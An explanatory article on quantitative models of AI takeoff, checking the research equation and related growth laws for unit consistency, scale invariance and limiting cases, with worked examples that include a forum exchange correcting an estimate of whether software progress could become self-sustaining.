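# Consistency and units checks on quantitative models of AI takeoff

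## The models and the checks

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from speeding up AI research a little to far exceeding human ability. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that this could happen fast. He wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. Computer scientists later described this feedback loop with equations, work that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. The models people now cite for dates and probabilities are from 2023 or later, and most of their mathematics comes from the economics of growth.

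A takeoff model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about computing power, research effort and the difficulty of further progress into a date, a duration or a probability. People build these models because the question involves too many factors to settle by intuition. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that modeling makes it explicit how the considerations are weighed, so readers who disagree with a guess can change it. It acknowledges that only some of its parameter values are based on data. A model can also show which uncertain inputs matter most. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran 200,000 simulations and found that one input, the yearly gain in the work AI does per unit of compute, accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress becomes self-accelerating.

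### The research equation

Most of the models share one equation. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, in a theory of growth in which new ideas become harder and harder to find. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the software level, a number for how good AI algorithms are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, so A doubles when that compute halves. By one such measure, based on training a model to the level of GPT-2 (an OpenAI language model from 2019), A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Other modellers measure the software level differently, and some write S instead of A. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how much A rises per unit of time.

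R is research effort, the labour and compute that go into improving AI software per unit of time. Its exponent λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much progress speeds up when more research is done in parallel. Doubling R doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

The exponent β describes how fast further improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of software, δ R^λ A^(−β). If β is positive and research effort stays constant, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues point to a similar pattern outside AI, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where stable growth has taken an ever larger research effort. The constant of proportionality, δ, sets the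 overall pace.

Jones had human researchers in mind, and better software does not produce more humans. It does produce more AI researchers. Ord writes this step as L = CA: AI labour equals the compute C available for it, multiplied by the software level. If each AI researcher needs half the compute it used to, the same chips can run twice as many. Putting C × A in place of R, and dividing by A again, gives

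growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, A is the only variable on the right-hand side, so its exponent decides the outcome. If λ is larger than β, the extra AI labour outweighs the growing difficulty and the growth rate rises as A rises. If β is larger, the growth rate falls. The returns to software research, r = λ/β, express this comparison as one number. If r is below 1, progress fizzles out, and if r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially. If r is above 1, there is a software intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration with no new hardware, and A reaches infinity at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes A would actually become infinite. They expect the equation to stop matching reality before then. As Cunningham and colleagues note, Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, since even fully automated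 research can fizzle out if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any of the papers. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. If the first doubling takes six months, the eleventh takes three. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8, and each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about a tenth. With the same six-month first doubling, the eleventh then takes 17 months.

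Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through more dramatic cases in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ignore stepping on toes, which amounts to setting λ = 1, and start from a doubling time of one month. With r = 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r = 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The r = 0.7 case still multiplies the software level by about 30 in the first year, even though its doublings keep slowing, so progress can be large when r is below 1. The value of r determines whether doubling times shrink, but how much they shrink also depends on λ.

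Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, but from here on r always means the ratio λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 at the point where λ = β, but they can differ elsewhere. In the first illustration above, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over any research, because r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and both can be measured from the record of human research. Forethought reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI: 1.4 for image recognition (with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called Boolean satisfiability problems. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a far lower figure, 0.32, for the productivity of the US economy as a whole. Software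 therefore looks unusually favourable to a feedback loop, but its central estimates fall on both sides of 1, and several are close enough to 1 that correcting a modest error in the equations could move them to the other side.

### The models

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023 by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the oldest of the ten models relevant here. It estimates how long it takes to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson expresses this gap in effective compute (physical training compute multiplied by the software level). His best guess is that the gap is a factor of 10,000, and he simulates how fast spending, better chips and better algorithms close it. Epoch AI built a similar chain into *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy. In GATE, investment buys effective compute, effective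 compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and an imaginary planner decides how much of the output to reinvest in AI. GATE has one research equation for hardware and one for software, both with research effort in dollars.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead based its April 2025 timelines forecast for the AI 2027 scenario on extrapolating the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI completes with a stated success rate. In December 2025 the group replaced that forecast with the AI Futures Model, which it has since updated. The model has 33 parameters and covers three stages: the automation of coding, the automation of "research taste" (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments), and any acceleration that follows. Thomas Kwa cut the parameters to eight and dropped the time horizon entirely in *A simpler AI timelines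 model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. One parameter in the larger model sets whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier. Changing it alone could move fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049, and Kwa did not think anyone could determine its value.

The other models focus on the feedback loop. Eth and Davidson ask whether software progress alone can sustain an explosion. Davidson and Thomas Houlden examine its speed and size in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Davidson, Halperin and colleagues connect several research sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), so that progress in one raises productivity in another and higher output pays for more research. Ord replaces smooth growth with separate rounds of improvement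 and studies how long each round takes, which is called the generation time. Tadepalli splits progress into the share of research tasks that AI can do and its output per unit of compute on those tasks, and shows that an explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

| Model | Main inputs | Output | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's Full Takeoff Model | Compute needed for human-level AI, size of the gap, spending, returns to research | Years from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks | Median 2.9 years, 10th to 90th percentile 0.8 to 12.5; median year for human-level AI 2043 |
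| *GATE* | Returns to hardware and software research, cost of expanding compute, compute needed for full automation | Yearly world output, investment and automation | 23% growth in 2027 on default settings |
| AI 2027 timelines forecast | Time-horizon trend, speed-up of research by AI | Date of a superhuman coder | Medians of 2027 to 2028 |
| Eth and Davidson, for Forethought | Software doubling times, growth in researcher numbers | r | Probably above 1 |
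| Davidson and Houlden | r, from computer-vision data | Speed and size of an explosion | Central r of 1.2, range 0.4 to 3.6, as Tadepalli lists it |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Time-horizon trend, compute and labour forecasts, research taste | Dates from automated coding to superintelligence | Superhuman coder in 2032 |
| Kwa, for METR | Eight parameters, plus forecasts of labour and compute | Share of AI research that AI can do, by year | 99% in 2032 (median) |
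| Davidson and colleagues | Automation by sector, spillovers between sectors, diminishing returns | Condition for explosive growth | Singularity within six years, given full automation of software research and 5% elsewhere |
| Ord | Gain per round, generation time | Type of growth | No singularity unless generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough |
| Tadepalli | Six growth rates and elasticities | Whether an explosion occurs | Yes in 49% of simulations |

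These results are sensitive to the equations as well as the data. When the AI Futures Project replaced its first model, its median date for full automation of coding became roughly three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes most of the shift to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and says that the modelling changed the team's views more than the new evidence did.

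### The checks

Anyone can run four checks on such equations without collecting any data.

The units check requires quantities that are added together or set equal to have the same unit. A driver with 60 kilometres to go at 40 kilometres per hour should divide, which gives 1.5 hours. Multiplying gives 2,400 square kilometres per hour, which is not a time, so the driver can see the mistake without knowing anything about the road. Exponents and anything inside a logarithm must be dimensionless, meaning pure numbers with no unit. The check is easiest where modellers declare their units. *GATE* measures hardware efficiency in operations per year per dollar and software efficiency in effective operations per actual operation. Multiplying the two and taking the inverse should give dollars per (effective operation per year), the unit the cost formula needs.

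A result is invariant if it stays the same when somebody changes an arbitrary choice, such as a unit, a scale or a reference date. For example, a day at 20 degrees Celsius is hotter than a day at 10 on any temperature scale. But the first number is twice the second only because of where the Celsius scale puts its zero, and in Fahrenheit the same days are at 68 and 50 degrees. Results from takeoff models can also depend on the choice of scale because, as Tadepalli points out, the level of AI technology "has no natural units". His estimate of β on its own would depend on the scale he picked for A. A ratio such as r is safer, since a change of scale alters its numerator and denominator together.

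Limiting cases test a formula where the answer is already known, for example by taking an input to zero, to infinity or to some familiar situation. Somebody who borrows 12,000 euros for 24 months without interest must pay back 500 euros a month. The standard repayment formula gives almost exactly 500 at interest rates just above zero, but at zero it divides zero by zero, so a program that doesn't handle this case separately crashes. In Kwa's model for METR, automating a fraction f of research tasks speeds up human work by a factor of 1/(1−f). When f = 0, the factor is 1, which correctly means no speed-up. As f approaches 1, the factor grows without limit, and this case needs more thought.

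Integration constants are the starting values that an equation for a rate of change leaves open. A tap that runs at ten litres a minute adds fifty litres to a bath in five minutes. Whether the bath overflows depends on how much water was in it before, and no amount of study of the tap will reveal that. The research equation is an equation for a tap. Tadepalli integrates it to get

A^β = A₀^β + βδ ∫ R^λ dt

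where the integral adds up research effort since the start and A₀ is the software level at the start. The modeller has to supply A₀. Anyone who fits the equation to cumulative research meets the same difficulty in another form, since people were doing AI research long before most datasets begin.

Physicists and engineers do all this out of habit. Some of it has been standard for decades in system dynamics, a method for simulating feedback loops that Jay Forrester founded at MIT in the 1950s. In *Tests for Building Confidence in System Dynamics Models* (1980), Forrester and Peter Senge included dimensional consistency and extreme conditions among their tests of a model's structure. To test extreme conditions, a modeller traces each equation for a rate of change back to the quantities it depends on, sets those to zero or infinity, and checks whether the rate still makes sense. For example,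 a factory with no goods in stock should not be shipping any. Forrester and Senge also warned that a modeller can always force units to balance by adding a parameter that corresponds to nothing in the world, and that needing such a parameter is often a sign that the structure is wrong. The constant δ in the research equation is an obvious candidate for such a parameter.

Forrester and Senge also held that no single test can validate a model, and a takeoff model can be coherent but far from true. An equation in which software doubles every year forever has consistent units and sensible limits, but it may still be false. *GATE*'s figure of 23% growth in 2027 is also consistent in its units. Epoch AI rejected that figure as "far too aggressive to be plausible" based on what its team knew about the economy, and added optional features to reduce it.

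A failed check also doesn't always invalidate a conclusion. The loan formula fails at zero interest and is right everywhere else. An equation that omits a conversion factor is unbalanced, but its numerical results are still correct if that factor equals 1 in the units used. An error matters more when a result is close to a threshold. Lowering r by 10% would leave the estimate of 3.5 for satisfiability solvers well above the threshold of 1, but it would reduce Tadepalli's baseline for efficiency from 1.07 to 0.96, so the model would no longer predict an explosion.

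## Do the units balance in the research equation?

They always do, because of δ. The left-hand side of dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β) is an amount of software per year. On the right, R^λ and A^(1−β) have units of their own, and δ gets whatever unit makes the two sides match. If a modeller counts R in researchers and A in some unit of software, the unit of δ is

(software units)^β × researchers^(−λ) per year

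When λ and β both equal 1, the unit of δ is software units per researcher per year, which is easy to understand. When both equal 0.5, it is the square root of a software unit per square root of a researcher per year. Ord describes δ as the productivity per researcher, but strictly that fits only when λ = 1.

The unit of δ depends on exponents that modellers estimate from data, so two values of δ are comparable only if the exponents are the same. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 researchers and a present software level of 1, and its software triples every year, a growth rate of 1.1 per year. One analyst fits the equation with λ = 0.6 and needs δ = 0.017 to reproduce that growth. Another uses λ = 0.3 and needs δ = 0.14. The second δ is eight times as large, which makes the researchers look far more productive. If both analysts count researchers in millions instead, their values become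 69 and 8.7, and the first is eight times as large. If they count in thousands, both values are 1.1.

The value of δ also depends on the unit of A, which the reference date sets. Software has risen 700-fold since 2019, so moving the reference date from 2019 to the present divides δ by 26 if β = 0.5 and by 136 if β = 0.75.

This can cause serious errors when a modeller varies one input and holds the others fixed to see how much each one matters. In the example, a modeller who counts researchers individually, keeps δ at 0.017 and lowers λ from 0.6 to 0.5 will find that the company's present growth rate halves to 0.55 per year. But that growth rate is observed, so a different guess about λ shouldn't change it. A modeller who counts researchers in thousands and makes the same change to λ, again holding δ fixed, finds no change in the growth rate.

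### Are odd units a fault?

Economists have argued about this for decades, because their production functions contain the same kind of constant. The Cobb-Douglas function, for example, sets output equal to a constant times capital to one power times labour to another, and the unit of the constant depends on the two powers. *Dimensional Analysis in Economics* (Alvarez Texocotitla, Alvarez Hernández and Alvarez Hernández, 2018) treats inconsistent units as an error that economists need to fix. It credits De Jong, who published a book on the subject in 1967, as probably the first to point out the problem, and cites William Barnett's 2004 analysis of the Cobb-Douglas function. *Main Concepts and Principles of Political Economy* (2023) takes the same view, on the grounds that economists, like physicists, deal with quantities.

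The main example in Alvarez Texocotitla and colleagues is the income of a household that rents out its capital and its labour. Textbooks write this as the price of capital times the amount of capital, plus the wage times the amount of labour. The model has no money, so the price of capital (in units of capital) is a pure number. The first term is then a quantity of goods and the second is a quantity of goods per year, so they can't be added. Replacing the price of capital with a yearly rate of return fixes the problem. The correction is fair but changes very little, because economists who write about a rental price usually mean rent per period, and if the period is one year, the number is the same.

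The second repair creates a worse problem than the one it fixes. It defines labour as the yearly change in population so that its units match those of capital, but this means a country with a stable population has no labour. Multiplying the population by the work each person does in a year would also have balanced the units and avoided this problem. Forrester and Senge warned about this kind of forced balance.

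A constant with strange units isn't evidence of a mistake. Engineers often model the stress in a thick liquid such as paint or ketchup as K times the rate of shearing to the power n. The power differs from liquid to liquid, and the unit of K changes with it. The formula works well, but engineers can't use K to rank two liquids with different values of n. Similarly, the strange units of δ are harmless while the exponents λ and β stay fixed, but it is a mistake to compare δ across fits with different exponents or to hold δ constant while changing them.

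### The equation without δ

There is also a way to avoid the problem altogether, which is to measure A and R relative to their present values, A₀ and R₀. Writing x for A/A₀ and y for R/R₀ turns the research equation into

dx/dt = g₀ y^λ x^(1−β), where g₀ = δ R₀^λ A₀^(−β)

At present x and y are both 1, so g₀ is the present growth rate of software. Its unit is "per year" whatever the exponents are, and researchers can estimate it without knowing λ or β. Both analysts in the example above would have g₀ = 1.1 per year. δ is hard to interpret on its own, but combined with the present values of R and A it gives a measurable growth rate.

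Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) use a similar method in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit this equation to data. The equation has three unknowns (λ, β and δ, which they write as θ), so they need data from at least three periods. They integrate the equation from a reference date to each of two later dates and divide one result by the other. δ cancels, and A appears only as a ratio to its value on the reference date. Research effort also appears only as a ratio, so counting researchers one by one or in thousands gives the same result. Switching from people to dollars is more than a change of unit, though, because doubling spending doesn't necessarily buy twice as much research. δ is also absent from Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion, which contain only exponents, so his simulations avoid the error of varying λ with δ fixed.

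The new form also separates the question of whether an explosion happens from the question of when. Suppose AI does all the research and compute is fixed, so that y = x. The equation becomes dx/dt = g₀ x^(1+λ−β). If λ is larger than β, solving it shows that x reaches infinity after

1 / ((λ − β) g₀) years

Changing g₀ moves the date of the singularity but doesn't affect whether one occurs. If g₀ is 1.1 per year when AI takes over, the singularity comes about 9 years later with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and about 18 years later with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, although r is 1.2 in both cases. Because r has no units, it can't determine a date without a quantity whose units include time, such as g₀.

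### A test that depended on the year

In an online discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a rough estimate of whether software progress could sustain itself on fixed hardware. He asked whether doubling the supply of AI labour would more than double the rate of software progress. If so, each improvement would bring the next one sooner.

His inputs were yearly multipliers. He thought software was improving by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and used 3.5. Compute for research was growing by a factor of 4. The workforce, adjusted for quality, was roughly doubling, but he discounted this to 1.6 because adding people in parallel raises output less than speeding up the same people. He also guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly. That corresponds to research effort proportional to compute^0.4 × labour^0.6, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5.

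Greenblatt then divided the improvement in software by the growth in research effort:

3.5 / (4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6) = 1.52

Greenblatt treated the result, 1.52, as the constant that converts research effort into software progress. Doubling labour would then give 1.52 × 2^0.6 = 2.30, which is more than 2, so the estimate favoured a self-sustaining acceleration. He called his argument a bit sloppy, warned that the outcome was very sensitive to the exact numbers, and put the overall probability at about 50%.

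A forum user called Deep replied that something had to be wrong with the test, because the choice of 2 was arbitrary. If extra labour returns more than is put in, that should be true of a quadrupling as well as a doubling. Deep also traced the problem to the constant, whose value depends on the period over which the multipliers are taken.

Redoing the arithmetic, which the discussion did not do, confirms both objections. The test fails in both cases, even though nothing about AI progress has changed. Using 4 in place of 2 gives 1.52 × 4^0.6 = 3.48, which is less than 4. With monthly multipliers, software that improves 3.5-fold in a year improves by a factor of 1.110 in a month, and research effort grows by a factor of 1.072. The constant drops to 1.035, so doubling labour gives 1.57, which is less than 2.

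| Period for the multipliers | Greenblatt's constant | Effect of doubling labour (must exceed 2) | Ratio of growth rates × 0.6 (must exceed 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.04 | 1.57 | 0.90 |
| Six months | 1.23 | 1.87 | 0.90 |
| One year | 1.52 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Two years | 2.30 | 3.48 | 0.90 |

With these inputs, the original test passes for periods longer than about eight months and fails for shorter ones. The constant is e raised to the product of the period's length and the difference between two growth rates. Its value therefore depends on the arbitrary choice of a year as the period, which is easy to miss because the constant is a pure number.

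Deep's replacement, in the last column, is a ratio of growth rates. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method. If software and research effort have both grown exponentially, then the growth rate of software, δ R^λ A^(−β), has been constant. That is possible only if λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, so

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

Both growth rates are per year (or per month), so the unit of time cancels in their ratio. Software that improves by a factor of 3.5 a year has a growth rate of ln 3.5, or 1.25 per year. Research effort grows at 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6, or 0.84 per year, so the ratio is 1.5. But with hardware fixed, only the labour part of research effort can grow, and labour has an exponent of 0.6, so the number to compare with 1 is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

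On Greenblatt's inputs, the corrected test narrowly fails. Deep noted that it gives 0.99 if software improves by a factor of 4 a year. At the bottom of Greenblatt's range, a factor of 3, it would give 0.79. Deep, who had worked through the problem with help from the AI model Claude and claimed no expertise, at first wrote 1.6 instead of 1.5 for the ratio, which was enough to push the result for a factor of 4 above 1. Greenblatt caught the mistake.

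Greenblatt agreed that his constant and the model behind it were wrong. He thought Deep's version was correct, though he wasn't confident in his own check of it. But he pointed out that Deep's calculation omitted a step. The factor of 3.5 is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The loop depends on the growth in useful AI labour from a fixed amount of compute, which may be faster, since better algorithms make AI researchers smarter as well as reducing the compute they need. Greenblatt had originally assumed that labour grows as the 1.1th power of the improvement in algorithms, which would raise 0.9 only to 0.99. After hearing from Tom Davidson, he thought a power of 2 was more likely. Squaring a multiplier doubles its growth rate, which raises 0.9 to 1.8.

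The units check therefore overturned the original calculation but not Greenblatt's view. Davidson's arguments raised Greenblatt's probability of accelerating progress to about 60%. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives roughly the same probability. Choosing between 0.9 and 1.8 requires a judgement about what A should measure, because both versions have consistent units.

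The corrected ratio is still rough, so the difference between 0.9 and 1 means little. Erdil and colleagues recommend it for back-of-the-envelope work and warn that it can mislead when λ is small. The forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also objects to the data used in such ratios. For example, counts of research papers miss ideas that come from other fields.

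### A law with a bare logarithm

Units cause a different problem in a law that Ord uses to show that growth can be faster than exponential without a finite-time singularity:

dA/dt = A log A

The inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested this form earlier. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he argues that each member of a network of n members benefits in proportion to log n, so the value of the whole network is proportional to n log n. He adds a term of this kind to the growth of "world knowledge", W, and gets dW/dt = W + W ln W. He liked the result partly because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. Ord's reasoning is similar. If each of A AI researchers contributes in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from each other, total progress is proportional to A log A.

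Neither equation balances as written. The left-hand side is per year and the right-hand side has no time in it. Kurzweil's earlier equations in the same appendix do include constants that could supply the missing unit, and Ord puts in a rate constant k when he discusses researchers. The logarithm needs a pure number, so A also has to be divided by some reference level A\*:

dA/dt = k A ln(A/A\*)

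Leaving out A\* is the same as setting it to 1 in whatever unit the modeller uses, so the choice of unit can determine whether the model predicts explosive growth or decline. Suppose there are 500 AI researchers and k is 1 per year. If A is measured in single researchers, ln 500 is 6.2, and the model predicts about 22 million researchers after a year. If A is measured in thousands, ln 0.5 is −0.69, and the model predicts only 152.

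Ord excludes the second outcome by requiring growth to be positive at every level from the starting point upwards, which he calls the positivity condition. For this law, this means A must start above A\*, because if it starts exactly at A\*, it stays there.

If the reference level A\* is one researcher, a lone researcher makes no progress, because there is nobody to learn from. Kurzweil's extra W avoids this odd result by letting each member contribute something alone. Since W + W ln W equals W ln(eW), where e is about 2.72, his equation is the same law with a reference level of 1/e instead of 1. The solution he prints, exp(e^t), belongs to the version without the extra W. When W starts at 1, the solution to his own equation is exp(e^t − 1), as Moravec (2003) found with algebra software in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. Both solutions grow doubly exponentially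 and differ only by a constant factor of e, so Kurzweil's slip has the same effect as a change in the unit of W.

In an earlier version of his notes, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) explains that he was "shifting and scaling all quantities to avoid constants". This is legitimate, and the form with x and y does the same for the research equation. But a reader who wants to calculate a date has to put the constants back.

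Ord's conclusion about singularities holds for any choice of constants. He finds the time it takes A to reach infinity by integrating 1/(dA/dt) over A. With u = ln(A/A\*), the integral becomes (1/k) ∫ du/u, which is infinite for every k and every A\*. So if A starts above the reference level A\*, it takes infinitely long to reach infinity, whatever the unit of A, the unit of time or the base of the logarithm.

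Moravec noticed that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. With dA/dt = k A (ln(A/A\*))², the same integral is finite, and A reaches infinity after 1/(k ln(A₀/A\*)) years. The singularity again occurs regardless of the constants, but its date depends on them. If k is 0.5 per year, the singularity is 2.9 years away when A starts at twice the reference level and less than a year away when A starts at ten times that level.

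## Does the verdict depend on how software progress is measured?

Changing units multiplies a quantity by a constant, but different scales for measuring AI software usually differ by more than a constant factor. Researchers could measure how many AI systems a given set of chips can run, how much compute it takes to train a system to a fixed standard, or what share of test questions a system gets right. A doubling on the first scale could be a quadrupling on the second and a rise from 98% to 99% on the third. If the research equation predicts an explosion on one scale and a fizzle on another, the prediction depends on the choice of scale.

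### Powers of A

Suppose one analyst measures software by A and another by A^p, where p is a fixed number such as 2. In percentage terms, A^p grows p times as fast as A. Rewriting the research equation in terms of A^p replaces β with β/p but does not change λ, because λ describes research effort.

The ratio λ/β therefore depends on the measure. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 it is 1.2, which means an explosion. An analyst who switches to A² gets 2.4, and one who switches to √A gets 0.6, which means a fizzle. The mistake is to keep assuming that research effort is proportional to the software level, which can be true of only one of these measures. Without that assumption, research effort on fixed compute is proportional to A^η, where η is the percentage by which AI's capacity for research rises when the software level rises by 1%. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λη−β), and an explosion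 requires

λη/β > 1

Switching from A to A^p divides both η and β by p, so this ratio stays the same, as these illustrative numbers show.

| Measure | λ | β | η | λ/β | λη/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A² | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| √A | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The date of the singularity doesn't change either. When A was growing at 1.1 per year at the time AI takes over, the singularity was about 9 years away. If we measure software by A² instead, the growth rate is 2.2 per year and λη − β is 0.05, which again gives about 9 years. From here on, r means λη/β, which equals λ/β when η is 1.

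Setting η = 1 defines a 1% rise in A as whatever improvement lets the same chips do 1% more research. This choice of measure is legitimate, but the modeller then needs a β that fits data on that measure. Greenblatt ran into this problem with his estimate. Squaring the gain in efficiency, which raised his result from 0.9 to 1.8, amounts to raising η from 1 to 2.

Because the level of technology has no natural units, Tadepalli estimates the ratio directly and never gives A a number. He uses the same kind of ratio of growth rates as Deep's corrected test, but replaces A with the efficiency of AI labour, which grows η times as fast:

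λη/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

### Logarithms and scales with a maximum

Some measures are not powers of each other. Ord's example is the Elo rating, which researchers use to compare chess and Go programs. Its statistical model gives each player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Elo is the logarithm of strength, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its strength rises by a third every year, which is exponential growth. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better. If a paper contrasts linear progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere, the difference may come only from the scales used.

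Taking a logarithm can also turn faster-than-exponential growth into exponential or slower growth. If A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on, it grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. Its logarithm grows as 0.05t², which is slower than any exponential. If A instead follows dA/dt = kA ln A, which Ord describes as faster than exponential, then B = ln A follows dB/dt = kB, which is exponential growth.

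A model with a singularity still has one after the same change. Ord argues that when a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. If A reaches infinity on a certain date, log A must reach infinity on that date too. He calls two measures similar if unbounded growth in either implies unbounded growth in the other. Similar measures therefore either both have a singularity or both lack one. The integral for the time to reach infinity gives the same result. Changing the measure multiplies each small step in A and the speed of A by the same factor, so the time each step takes is unchanged.

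Measuring progress on a scale with a maximum can remove the singularity. Ord compares an AI system's average time between failures with its success rate. If the system stops making mistakes at some date, the time between failures goes to infinity, but the success rate reaches only 100%. The table shows this for a hypothetical system whose failure rate starts at 100% and falls by ten percentage points a year.

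| Year | Tasks per failure | Logarithm (base 10) of tasks per failure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 8 | 5 | 0.70 | 80% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 9.9 | 100 | 2 | 99% |
| 10 | infinite | infinite | 100% |

Tasks per failure follow the research equation with λη − β = 1 and have a singularity in year ten, as does their logarithm. The success rate rises in a straight line and has no singularity. Physicists call a singularity that comes only from the choice of scale a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his coordinates.

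Ord thinks the time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures, so it could become infinite without AI being better than people at everything. The same could happen with computing efficiency. An AI system with unlimited effective compute might still be poor at work that nobody can score automatically, since much recent progress has relied on automatic scoring.

The table also shows why a short run of data can mislead. On the scale of tasks per failure, a 1% improvement always makes progress 2% faster. On the logarithmic scale in year five, a 1% improvement makes progress only 0.69% faster, so an analyst with only those data would see diminishing returns and expect a fizzle. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Tadepalli makes such an assumption by building his equations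 from powers of A. He defines an explosion as a sustained rise in the growth rate and notes that in his model this always comes with a singularity, which follows from the form of his equations.

For takeoff, software progress should be measured by how much research AI can do. If a system that fails one task in a hundred can do ten times as much research as one that fails one in ten, tasks per failure is a better measure than the success rate. If it can do only 10% more, the success rate is better, and the singularity in tasks per failure has no effect on the feedback loop.

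### Efficiency data and capability gains

In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson choose this scale by definition. They count a capability gain as a doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. This sets η = 1. Nobody has measured software this way, so they start from efficiency data and adjust.

Their main evidence is the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, which is based on the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard. They warn that this estimate doesn't translate directly into a condition for an explosion, because their simple model of the loop depends on the cost of running AI. They also give 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need to learn, and a rough 4 for algorithms in general. They get the 4 by dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and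 computer science degrees, and they advise treating it with particular caution.

Two adjustments raise the estimates. Techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and giving a model tools, and methods that make a finished model run faster both multiply the gains from better training. Eth and Davidson think these could raise r by up to a factor of 2. Capability gains that the efficiency data miss could plausibly raise it by another factor of 2. Their best guess after both adjustments is about 1 to 4. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2. Researchers had growing amounts of compute for experiments during past software progress, and a software intelligence explosion would happen without that growth.

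Doubling r for capability gains is equivalent to raising η from 1 to 2 while keeping the efficiency data. The report doesn't apply its adjustments to individual fields. If we do, and assume that fixed hardware halves r as it halves the overall range, the estimate for image recognition is 0.7 without the upward adjustments and 2.8 with both at their maximum, a factor of 4. The statistical uncertainty in the original estimate, from 0.8 to 2.4, is a factor of 3. For this field, the choice of what to count as software progress therefore matters slightly more than the noise in the data.

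More than a year later the problem was still unsolved. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find it frustrating that nobody knows how A should weigh efficiency against capability. Their authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They consider two simple cases:

- All progress makes AI cheaper to run. Doubling A then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so η = 1.
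- All progress makes AI cheaper to train. A company with fixed compute then gets a more capable system, and the number of copies it can run doesn't rise. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still grows in proportion to A, and describe this assumption as potentially questionable.

Both cases lead to the condition λ/β > 1. But existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, so they belong to the second case, in which η = 1 is a guess. Among them are the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues take from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three fields of AI. Those estimates would become 0.6 to 0.95 if η were 0.5, all too low for an explosion, and 2.4 to 3.8 if η were 2. One reason Chan and colleagues give for a value above 1 is that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

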